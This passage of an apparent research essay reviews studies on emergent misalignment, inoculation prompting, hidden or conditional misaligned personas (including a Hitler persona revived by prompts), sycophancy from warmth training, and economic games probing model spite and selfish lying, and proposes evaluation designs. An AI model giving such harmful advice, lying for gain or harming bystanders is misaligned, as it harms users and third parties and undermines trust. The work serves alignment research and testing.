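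The researchers also made a worse version of the medical answers. For example, where the milder version wrongly advised taking iron supplements, the worse one told the user to eat a rusty nail. The questions stayed the same, but misalignment rose significantly. That looks like an effect of content, but the model was also less likely to give such answers before training, and the researchers suspect that this matters.

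A commenter on the post doubts that these results show broad misalignment. Both the training data and the test questions ask for open-ended advice, so the model doesn't have to generalise very far. The commenter adds that on a set of questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 5.7% of the time, against 5.2% for a version trained not to refuse. One of the post's authors replied that murdering a husband is far removed from taking the wrong vitamin, even if both are advice. Both have a point, but these results don't establish that training a model on vengeful advice would affect how it writes a rota.

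Bad medical advice also differs from vengeful advice in that it harms the person asking, while a plan to sabotage a colleague harms someone else, supposedly on the user's behalf. Either incompetence or malice could explain bad medical advice. A model might learn disloyalty to users from bad medical advice and excessive loyalty from vengeful advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to misaligned behaviour and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign a model, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a model had derived from the same material did. The format or the model-written phrasing must therefore play a part. Fifty angry posts copied from a forum could have much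 less effect than fifty replies written by Claude, even if the advice were equally vengeful.

### Tastes that nobody shares

One experiment crossed something like tone with something like content. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on short answers to questions about taste. Each answer named something few people like, such as out-of-tune recorder solos for a question about music. The model then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the usual test questions. Training on answers that named popular things, for the same kinds of question, had a notably smaller effect.

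Woodruff then made four sets of longer answers, which combined popular or unpopular tastes with mild or strong wording. Training on unpopular tastes misaligned the model even when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length.

Liking bad music harms nobody, so it is odd that this content should matter. One commenter asks whether the model had become evil or merely contrary. A model that advises selling fake designer handbags for quick money could be either, because doing so is both harmful and unpopular. The commenter suggests testing the model on unpopular but sensible opinions, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A merely contrary model should agree with them.

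Another commenter thinks manner might matter after all. Someone who names a terrible band with a smirk is looking for a reaction, and might well go on to say something outrageous about Hitler, while someone who is embarrassed to admit liking the same band probably just likes it. The commenter proposes training on sheepish versions of the answers.

Assistants aren't supposed to rage at users' colleagues, so fifty furious but constructive replies might teach the copy trained on them that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules. It might then break others, and the resulting harm would come from this lesson about rules and have little to do with anger. One way to check would be to train another copy on replies that are just as improper for an assistant but good-natured, such as sound advice delivered as a string of dirty jokes.

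### A kinder tone

If a model trained on a tone also learns the behaviour that usually accompanies that tone in human writing, both kind and angry tones should have side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this for warmth on five models. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and accuracy. Training on the rewrites raised the models' error rates on factual and medical questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user had stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

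For three of the models, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained copies on the same replies rewritten in a cold, neutral style. These copies did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. So fine-tuning in general can't explain the warm models' mistakes.

This is some of the strongest evidence that training on tone can change what a model tells people. The change is also plausible because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others. By the same logic, a model trained to sound furious might be more likely to blame people and recommend retaliation.

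The side effects were fairly specific, however. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their accuracy fell most when the user expressed sadness, with errors rising 11.9 points, while anger made no significant difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that a model trained on emotional replies will go along with whatever the user feels, although these models were trained for warmth, not anger.

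I'm less sure that the rewriting changed only the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues include "validating language" in their definition of a warm style, and telling people their feelings make sense is close to telling them they are right. A furious rewrite would have the same problem. "What a thief!" expresses anger, but it also asserts that the colleague is guilty.

Cheung and Yang found that the effect of a warm tone depends on the conversations in which a model learns it. Training on generically warm replies raised the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, in two of their four models. They then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the replies to be warm but de-escalating. Training on these pairs lowered jailbreak success in all four models compared with the originals, and still made the models warmer. Rewriting only the users'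 messages recovered much of the safety but made the models no warmer. Adding the de-escalating replies restored the warmth and kept the safety. So a warm tone needn't make a model less safe, and the same might be true of an angry tone with carefully chosen training conversations.

Some of that safety may be a matter of wording. Their example of a safe response to a request for torture instructions apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help once the user explains.

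### Naming the trait during training

Writing four sets of replies takes a lot of work and may still not fully separate tone from content. In October 2025, two groups published another approach, called inoculation prompting (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). They leave the replies unchanged but add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it after training. If the method works, the model shows the trait much less than it would have after ordinary training on the same replies.

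This is probably because the prompt already accounts for the contempt, so training changes the weights less. In the earlier example, the model gave "thief" a probability of 0.02. With the instruction "You write with open contempt", the probability might already be 0.4, which would cut the token's loss from 3.9 to 0.9. The size of the gradient on the token's score is 1 minus the token's probability, so it would fall from 0.98 to 0.6.

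Tan and colleagues separated two features that always occurred together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included a statement that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the finished model answered ordinary questions in English but often in capitals. When the statement was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The separation wasn't perfect, because the statement about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning the capitals. This didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model.

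The same method worked on emergent misalignment. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The instruction also reduced misalignment in models trained on Woodruff's unpopular tastes, although those replies contain no malice. Tan and colleagues infer that the model somehow perceives malicious intent in such data, and that the instruction accounts for it.

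For the vengeful replies, the instruction could name only the tone: "You write in a furious, contemptuous tone." If a model trained with this instruction neither ranted nor drew up unfair rotas, while one trained without it did both, that would suggest that the unfairness depended on the fury. The model trained without the instruction would have imitated the replies by taking on the character of an angry speaker, and the wider harm would have come with that character. The harm would be just as real, but developers might be able to prevent it by dealing with the tone. If the model trained with the instruction didn't rant but still drew up unfair rotas, it must have learned the unfairness from the vengeful plans.

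This test would work only if the instruction brought out the tone alone. A model told to be furious may also recommend sabotage more often, and the instruction would then account for some of the content as well. Researchers can check for this before training by giving the original model the instruction and counting the vengeful plans it proposes. This check matters because Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training were generally better at suppressing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their tests.

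Wichers and colleagues ran something close to the tone-only test on flattery, and found that a model's gushing tone could be reduced without reducing its deference to users. They trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant praises the user, agrees and then works through the problem. The trained model also tended to agree with wrong answers. Adding instructions during training to praise the user or gush made the finished model praise users less, but most of these instructions left its agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. Most instructions to treat the user's answer as correct did reduce that agreement.

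That result suggests that a model inoculated against fury might give vengeful advice politely. But agreeing with wrong answers isn't spite, Gemma 2B is a very small model, and the method was sensitive to trivial changes in wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it work poorly.

Another experiment applied the method to real hostility, using 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Training with instructions such as one asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" lowered the finished model's harassment score. The experiment measured only how abusive and how persuasive the replies were, so it doesn't show whether anything else changed.

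A different approach is to intervene inside the model. Researchers can often find a trait direction, which is a direction in a model's internal activations along which texts that show a trait differ from texts that don't. Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks such a direction during training. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, each training pass replaces h with

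h − (h · v)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. Training can't lower the loss by moving activations along v at that layer, because the model deletes any such movement. Preventative steering does the reverse and adds a multiple of v during training. The model already leans towards the trait, so the examples have less need to push it there. In both methods, the finished model runs without the intervention.

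Either method could use an anger direction to run a version of the tone-only test without an instruction. If blocking anger during training also prevented the unfair rotas, the model would again seem to have learned them through the anger. But a direction found by comparing furious replies with calm ones might also include a wish to hurt people, in which case the test would not isolate tone.

### Has the trait gone, or only the cue?

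Inoculation may sometimes work regardless of what the added sentence says. If the same sentence appears in every training prompt, the model may learn to behave as trained when it sees that sentence, so removing it would suppress the behaviour. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) calls this conditionalization and looks for it in seven experiments based on those of Tan and Wichers. If it happens with the vengeful replies, the tone instruction could remove the unfair rotas even if the rotas had nothing to do with fury.

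The researchers trained some models with irrelevant sentences in the prompts, such as a statement that honey never spoils. In several experiments, these sentences partly suppressed the trained traits, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt did. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed traits the researchers wanted to keep, along with the traits named in the prompts. When the researchers replaced the fixed sentence with thousands of rephrasings, the wanted traits mostly recovered, but in many cases so did the unwanted ones.

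The pattern was inconsistent. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made both traits spread more, but with bad medical advice only one of them made a difference. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers themselves believe that inoculation, when it works well, mostly does what its inventors say.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the suppressed behaviour can come back. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When asked its name with no system prompt, the model claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers in seven out of ten training runs, compared with 31% without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt restored, it did so nearly every time. Even a prompt telling it never to adopt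 unexpected characters could bring back the Hitler persona. A model inoculated against fury might likewise become furious when an operator tells it to stay calm.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. The similarity of these states was a better predictor of how strongly the behaviour returned than the wording of the prompts.

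The same problem weakens one of the controls for insecure code, the models trained on insecure code that users had asked for. Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions into prompts that, like the training data, mentioned a class and legitimate purposes. The GPT-4.1 model trained on requested insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for the GPT-4o model.

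Adding harmless examples to the training data can hide a trait in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a prompt about a bored user's road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. An advice model trained on vengeful replies only about cheating partners, mixed with harmless advice, could pass general tests and still give a jealous husband harmful advice.

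*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection that any cue would be enough to contain the trait. Training Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious replies raised its score for evil to about 92 out of 100. The score reached only 32 when inoculation prompts asked for evil, and 33 with preventative steering along an evil direction. Random sentences and neutral instructions left 97% and 95% of the trait in place, and a random vector did no better than the random sentences.

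Other experiments support this. In Tan and colleagues' work on insecure code, a placebo prompt worded much like an effective one, but with no mention of faulty code, did not prevent the misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts naming the trait worked better than placebos in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strongest of these prompts reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. A model that had merely learned to misbehave when given that prompt should have misbehaved most in this test.

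Grant and colleagues still found that context mattered. Most of the evil that had survived inoculation disappeared when they tested a model under a different system prompt from the one used in training. They also trained on malicious replies written entirely in capital letters. Using one fixed prompt to request evil suppressed the capitals as well as the evil, even though the prompt didn't mention capitals. When they sampled from three different prompts, the model wrote about 55% of its text in capitals, compared with 99% without inoculation.

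This complicates the tone-only test. If a prompt about evil can suppress capital letters, a prompt about fury might suppress vengeful plans that have nothing to do with fury. At a minimum, researchers would have to vary the wording of the tone instruction, train another copy with equally varied but irrelevant instructions, and test both copies with and without prompts that mention anger. Fair rotas would be most informative if they appeared only after training with the tone instruction and stayed fair when a prompt mentioned anger.

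## Choices in which harming someone has a price

An unfair rota is better evidence of ill will than a furious letter, but drawing one up costs the model nothing. Carelessness could produce it, and so could indifference to the employees. A priced choice, in which harming someone costs the chooser something stated, is a stricter test. For example, a model might have to pick one of these options and reply with a single letter:

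- A: you get 10 points and the other player gets 10.
- B: you get 8 points and the other player gets 2.

A model that chooses B gives up 2 points to make the other party lose 8. Under the earlier utility formula, it would do so only if b, the weight on the other's losses, were above 0.25. A selfish model would choose A, and so should a model that has learned only to sound furious. The answer is a single letter, so scoring it doesn't require judging tone.

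A model that answers with a single letter can still choose B by mistake. To check, the tester can replace B with an option that gives the model 8 points and leaves the other player with 10. Nobody gains from that option, so a model that picks it as often as B has either misread the rules or isn't choosing based on points.

### Destroying someone's money

The simplest game gives two strangers 10 points each and lets one of them give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's. If they play once and anonymously, few motives other than spite could explain doing so. The target has done nothing that deserves punishment, and the harm can't deter anyone because the target never learns who caused it and the two never meet again. Giving the target fewer points at the start also rules out envy.

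A competitive player might still accept a loss to finish further ahead. The tester can make a lead meaningless by giving the two players different kinds of losses, such as part of a task budget for the model and time in a queue for the target. The prompt may also suggest the answer, because a player whose only possible action is to destroy money may assume it is supposed to do so. Watson and colleagues avoided this problem by also letting people add to a partner's score.

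This game would be the cleanest test, but most of the evidence about language models comes from games that leave more motives open.

### Refusing a low offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who rejects an offer of 20 gives up 20 points to take 80 from the proposer, which requires b to be above 0.25. For an offer of s points, b must be above s / (100 − s).

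In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked both ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for the lowest offer they would accept. GPT-4o averaged 10 points, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged about 7. Even if spite were the models' only reason for rejecting offers, those averages would correspond to a b of only 0.11 and 0.07. DeepSeek-R1's average of 22 would correspond to 0.28. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, Qwen and Llama models accepted lower offers than people did, with DeepSeek again the exception.

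A responder may reject an offer because it is unfair, to teach the proposer a lesson, or because the proposer would end up with more points than the responder. A tester can rule out the first reason by having a random draw set the offer, and the second by making the game anonymous and playing it only once. The tester can rule out the third by starting the responder with 200 points, so that the proposer can't end up ahead.

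Without these changes, a scrupulous model can look spiteful. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a small set of choices that followed a moral rule. As a proposer it always offered an equal split, but as a responder it accepted offers only about half the time. Adding a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give away, can help distinguish scruples from spite. According to *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), two types of player can insist on equally high offers even though one would give away a lot as dictator and the other nothing. The generous player's rejections are harder to explain as spite.

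### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado also gave models two games in which they could give up 6 points to remove 30 from someone who had behaved badly. In second-party punishment, the model and its partner each started with 100 points. The model had given its partner 50, which the game doubled, but the partner had given nothing back. In third-party punishment, the model was a bystander, and one player had gained 30 points by making another lose 50. The table shows how often models from three of the four developers chose to punish, out of 100 trials each.

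| Model | Wrong done to the model | Wrong done to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

Taken alone, the Gemini and DeepSeek figures would suggest that b is above 0.2. But harm has the same price in both games, so a model with a fixed b should behave the same way in each. GPT-4o hardly ever punished wrongs done to itself and almost always punished wrongs done to a stranger, which looks more like enforcing a norm than holding a grudge. The reasoning models mostly punished less, but they also cooperated less in other games. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 was withdrawing from costly social behaviour rather than becoming hostile.

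A model might punish in these games to deter future offenses, because the prompts describe future interaction as uncertain. It might also punish out of envy, because the offender has more points than the model in both games. A better test would offer the same 6-for-30 trade against someone who has done nothing wrong and has fewer points than the model, with no further rounds. A model that punishes offenders 90% of the time and blameless players 2% of the time is punitive but shows little sign of wider spite.

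The bystander game in *Outraged AI* has no future rounds, and the price of wiping out the divider's earnings varies from 0 to 9 points. If the divider kept 16 of the 30 points, b must be above 0.06 for the bystander to pay 1 point, and above 0.56 to pay 9. The study compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, with 1,159 people. The people punished less as the price rose and more as the division became more unequal. The models punished far more often than the people did, and the price generally affected them less.

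The models punished a 16 to 14 split much more than an equal one, and punished more unequal splits about as much as 16 to 14. This is strong evidence against spite as the main motive, because a spiteful bystander would have little reason to spare someone who had divided the points equally. The bystander gives up no more to destroy that person's 15 points than to destroy another's 16. The models seem to have followed a rule that any unfairness deserves punishment.

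The same study also shows that emotion can affect a choice that contains no emotional language. When participants had to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before deciding, people punished more, and the effect was even larger in three of the four models. Writing a paragraph of contempt might have a stronger effect than giving two ratings. A model trained on furious replies might therefore choose more harm after writing an angry explanation than when it answers with only a letter, so testers should try both formats.

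*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain as fairness. In its game, players put tokens into a shared pot and can then pay to penalise one another. The option to penalise raises people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered the models' contributions, because the models tended to penalise the players who had contributed most. Where this pattern was strongest, it was present in the first round, so it didn't begin as revenge for earlier penalties. The wording of the penalty didn't explain it either.

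Paying to hurt the most generous player looks more like spite than any other behavior in the punishment games. Envy of that player's earnings probably isn't the reason, because everyone shares the pot and the largest contributors keep the least. But the models may have confused a high contribution with a high penalty. Asking them to calculate everyone's earnings before and after a penalty would show whether they understood what they were doing.

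### Giving up points for a lead

Other games let a player sacrifice points to get ahead of an opponent. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, used games like this to look for envy in eight models. One offered these options:

| Option | Own points | Opponent's points | Lead | Best choice if b is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | between 0.2 and 1 |
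| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | never the single best |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 | above 1 |

The last column is calculated from the points shown, using the utility formula. In the study's main example, a Qwen 3 model first chose A, then switched to C after learning that its opponent had made an aggressive move. The switch cut the model's own points from 5 to 1 and its opponent's from 7 to −1. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite-driven.

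Retaliation or a miscalculation seems a more likely reason for the switch from A to C than a wish to be ahead or a steady wish to harm. Compared only with A, C does look spiteful, since it gives up 4 points to remove 8. But a model that wanted to be ahead could have chosen B, which would have given it the same lead and three more points of its own. A steady wish to harm doesn't explain the choice well either, because C only ties with B and D when b is exactly 1. The example is a single transcript chosen to illustrate the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often Qwen did this.

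Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time in this game. Claude explained that both models would gain and that it would keep a modest lead, but choosing B means giving up 1 point so that the opponent gets 5 fewer. This is a small example of why choices can reveal more than explanations. The motive was probably competition, though, because the prompts described a scored evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind.

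Ranking players can make it rational for one to give up points to harm another, even without ill will. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a tournament in which players can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points. A player who cares only about points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about the final ranking should do it whenever they lose no points by it, and should even give up a few points for the chance. The paper suggests splitting the players into two groups, which can stop them from competing for rank with the opponents they meet, but a test of spite can simply leave out the ranking.

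### Selfishness in 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, making 826,990 decisions. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

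Defecting in the last round harms the other player but always earns the defector more, so GPT-5 Nano's low score isn't evidence of spite. Cooperating in that round is more informative, because it gives up points to benefit the other player. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, the opposite of what a spiteful player would do.

Cooperation in the study also depended on past and future rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but less than 5% after a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. A test of spite that includes an earlier offence or a later round could easily measure retaliation or concern for reputation instead.

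Behaviour also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The older results for GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are so a poor guide to current models, and newer models have since replaced even the ones Affonso tested.

### Testing after hostile training

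No study seems to have trained a model on hostile or vengeful text and then tested it with choices in which harming someone has a price. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because none of the results above show what training on fifty vengeful replies would change.

In the closest experiment, from *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questionnaire items answered as an extremely narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian person would. The answers only agreed or disagreed with a statement, so they contained no angry prose. The models then played a game in which they knew the payoffs and sent a message to a player who didn't.

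In three trials, lying raised the model's payoff and lowered the other player's. Models trained on all three traits lied in an average of 1.44 of these trials, compared with 1.03 for the original models. Greater selfishness would explain the increase, since the lies benefited the model. In three other trials, telling the truth helped the other player and lowered the model's payoff little or not at all. Models trained on all three traits told the truth about as often as the original models (2.31 times compared with 2.41), but those trained only on narcissism did so 1.81 times.

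That second result is a little closer to spite, because some of those lies denied another player a benefit without earning the model anything. But the average combines trials where honesty didn't reduce the model's payoff with trials where it reduced it slightly, and the model never had to give up any payoff to lie. The experiment does show that a small amount of training on attitudes can affect choices with payoffs. Running the same test after training on vengeful replies, with a harmful option that lowers the model's own payoff, would be a fairly small extension.

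### Do the points mean anything?

A sceptic could say that losing points doesn't matter to a model. Some models might indeed fail the basic check of reliably preferring more points to fewer. In *Outraged AI*, GPT-3.5 punished more when doing so took more of its own points, so the loss didn't deter it.

There is some evidence that newer models do try to earn points for themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to separate questions and used those estimates to predict how they would play the last rounds of several games. Every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game, so asking a model what it would sacrifice is no substitute for observing how it plays.

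A second objection is that models were trained on text about these games. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found references to the academic literature in models' explanations of their dictator-game offers. When the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers moved towards zero, and the Llama 4 models' offers dropped to zero. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more ultimatum offers, as it does in people, but notes that the models may have learned this from descriptions of the human experiments.

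A model that rejects a low offer may be repeating a well-known human response. But I'd be cautious about treating the disguised version as the model's true preference, because the currency trade replaced another player with an institutional buyer, and most people would also feel less need to be generous to a bank.

The third objection is that a fine-tuned model might play the villain because the game suggests that role. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, told three older models to act as selfish or unselfish players in trust games, and the assigned role affected the results more than the choice of model or game. Cook and colleagues found much weaker effects when they assigned the biographies of 60 fictional people to newer models. Only Gemma 3's offers depended strongly on the biography. Perhaps models can act on an explicit instruction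 to be selfish more easily than on a biography.

If a vengeful model accepts a loss to hurt others only when the prompt mentions players and points, it has probably learned to play a villain in games. That would be worth knowing, but we couldn't infer from it how the model would divide a bonus outside a game.

### Varying the price and hiding the game

Testing a range of prices helps to distinguish a preference from a fixed rule or random answers. Suppose a model can remove h points from a blameless stranger at a cost of c. If its choices are somewhat noisy, a standard way to describe them is

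P(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b·h − c) / τ)),

where τ measures the noise. The model chooses harm half the time when c equals b·h. With h = 20, b = 0.25 and τ = 2, it would do so 92% of the time when harm is free, 82% at a price of 2, 50% at 5 and 18% at 8. A model that chooses harm 30% of the time at every price isn't weighing the cost, so fitting a b to its answers would be meaningless.

The stakes should vary too. An agent with a fixed b would make the same choices, apart from noise, if every payoff were multiplied by ten. But *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that models' behaviour in ultimatum games depended on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a human or an AI. An estimate of b from a single game could therefore be misleading.

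The tester can hide the game by building the same trade into ordinary work. Suppose an agent books meeting rooms and is told to save as much of its budget as possible. Its own team already has a room and doesn't need another, but the booking system lets the agent cancel another team's reservation for a £20 fee. The tester can vary the fee from £0 to £50 and use a program to count the cancellations in the log. The agent should sometimes face the same fee for cancelling a reservation that nobody needs, because a confused agent might use any option it is given.

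All four copies from the proposed tone-and-content experiment and a neutral fine-tune could take this test. If only the copies trained on vengeful advice pay to cancel, and do so less often as the fee rises, their training has probably made them somewhat willing to harm strangers. If they cancel only when it is free, they may just have become careless.

The tester should also ask each copy to advise a human who is making the same booking. Cook and colleagues found that Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout advised a dictator to offer almost nothing, but offered roughly half when told to take the dictator's place. Training on vengeful advice might likewise change what a model recommends without much changing its own choices.

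## Whether the trait reaches other topics, roles and self-descriptions

A trait learned from the fifty vengeful replies might appear in situations other than giving advice about a room booking or making the booking. The less a situation resembles the training data, the fewer of the five candidate explanations can account for harm in it. Researchers could therefore order their tests from most to least similar to the training data and see where the harm stops.

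### Five tests, from near to far

| Test | Example | Candidates that predict harm |
|---|---|---|
| New grievance | A user's neighbour has cut down her hedge, and she asks what to do. | Genre, belief about users, persona, disposition |
| Neutral question | A user asks which of two heaters is safer. | Persona, disposition |
| Another format | A manager wants a one-line summary of each of six job applications. | Persona, disposition |
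| Acting after provocation | An agent runs an office calendar, and one employee insults it. | Persona, disposition |
| Acting without provocation | The same agent assigns shifts to employees who have all been polite. | Disposition, perhaps persona |

In each test, researchers would compare a copy of the model trained on vengeful replies with one trained on constructive replies, and count harm rather than rudeness. The last column omits wording and tone because a model that had learned only those could be rude in all five tests without harming anyone.

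If the vengeful copy tells the user with the hedge to poison the neighbour's roses, any of the four explanations listed for that test could be right. Testing the copy on a calm user who wants to stay on good terms, like the one who had forgiven her colleague, would help narrow them down.

The neutral question about heaters contains no grievance that could prompt the genre of emotionally charged advice, so a dangerous answer would suggest a persona or a disposition. A safe answer wouldn't rule out ill will, which might be directed only at people who have done wrong. The summaries test whether the harm occurs only when the model gives advice. A model could harm one applicant by listing her career gaps and leaving out her achievements, without writing anything that sounds hostile.

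In the provocation test, the employee should insult the agent rather than its user, because an agent that takes revenge for an angry user may only be doing what the user seems to want. A vindictive persona may also need provocation, so a model that has adopted one could punish the rude employee and treat everyone else fairly. Harm to polite employees would favour a general disposition, but the agent would have to give something up to cause that harm before the test could distinguish spite from carelessness.

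No study seems to have run all five tests on a model trained on vengeful advice. The evidence comes from models trained on other harmful traits.

### New topics

The closest evidence on whether the trait extends to a new grievance comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, a November 2026 study of five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers trained the models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other topic and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. They also trained versions to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to produce models that showed each trait to very different degrees.

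For a given pair of topics, the rates of the trait on each followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where p_trained is how often the trait appears on the training topic and p_new is how often it appears on the new one. Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of topics. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives vengeful advice about colleagues half the time would then do so about neighbours 16% of the time. One that does so about colleagues 90% of the time would reach 41%.

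The rule fitted 14 pairs of topics well, with an R² of at least 0.9. It was less reliable for a model that the researchers had left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B, for example, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Training only the last three layers gave lower slopes than training only the first three, for all ten pairs of topics. In the invented example, a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6 would cut the rate of vengeful answers about neighbours from 41% to 27%, while the rate for colleagues, the training topic, would stay at 90%.

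Sycophancy was about as common on a new topic as on the training topic, whichever layers the researchers trained. Endorsing users' anger in the belief that they want this is a kind of sycophancy. If that is what the model has learned, its vengeful advice might carry over to new grievances almost undiminished, while other kinds of harmful advice might fade. A high rate of vengeful advice about neighbours would then be poor evidence of ill will.

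All of those topics involve advice, so the study doesn't cover the more distant tests. Li and colleagues, who found that harmful replies became rarer with distance from the training data, offer a way to decide how distant a test is. They take the original model's activations at the last token of a prompt, h, and the average of such activations over the training prompts, μ. The distance is then

1 − (h · μ) / (|h| |μ|),

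which is near 0 when a prompt puts the model in almost the same state as the training prompts. The calculation needs only the model as it was before fine-tuning. Researchers could use it to order the five tests in advance, instead of guessing whether a job summary is further from a grievance than a calendar is.

The measure is less reliable than the correlations suggest. Li and colleagues reported the layer where the pattern was strongest and averaged the harm over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. In three of their four training sets, the prompts closest to the data were also the most open-ended, so a request for two numbers might produce little harm simply because it leaves little room for any.

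Small changes to a prompt also affected the harm scores. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, the average harm score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A tester who used only one wording for each of the five tests could find or miss the trait by chance.

### New formats

Changing the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, roughly halved the misbehaviour of Li and colleagues' models. That suggests the change was uneven and tied to the form of the examples. Two studies that trained models on extremely short answers found what looks more like a coherent trait.

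The models in the study by Lulla and colleagues also told more selfish lies in a game. Their training sets were small and came from published personality questionnaires, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism, up to 64 for psychopathy and about 140 for all three together. Half of the answers agreed and half disagreed, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing. The researchers also trained "light" versions for comparison, using the same items with the opposite answers. Training both versions of the four sets on seven original models produced 56 fine-tuned ones.

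They then gave the models a different questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data and is scored from 1 to 5. Models trained on the Machiavellianism items scored 4.22 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the original models, and the light versions scored below the originals. The traits weren't very distinct, however, since even the models trained on narcissism or psychopathy scored highest on Machiavellianism.

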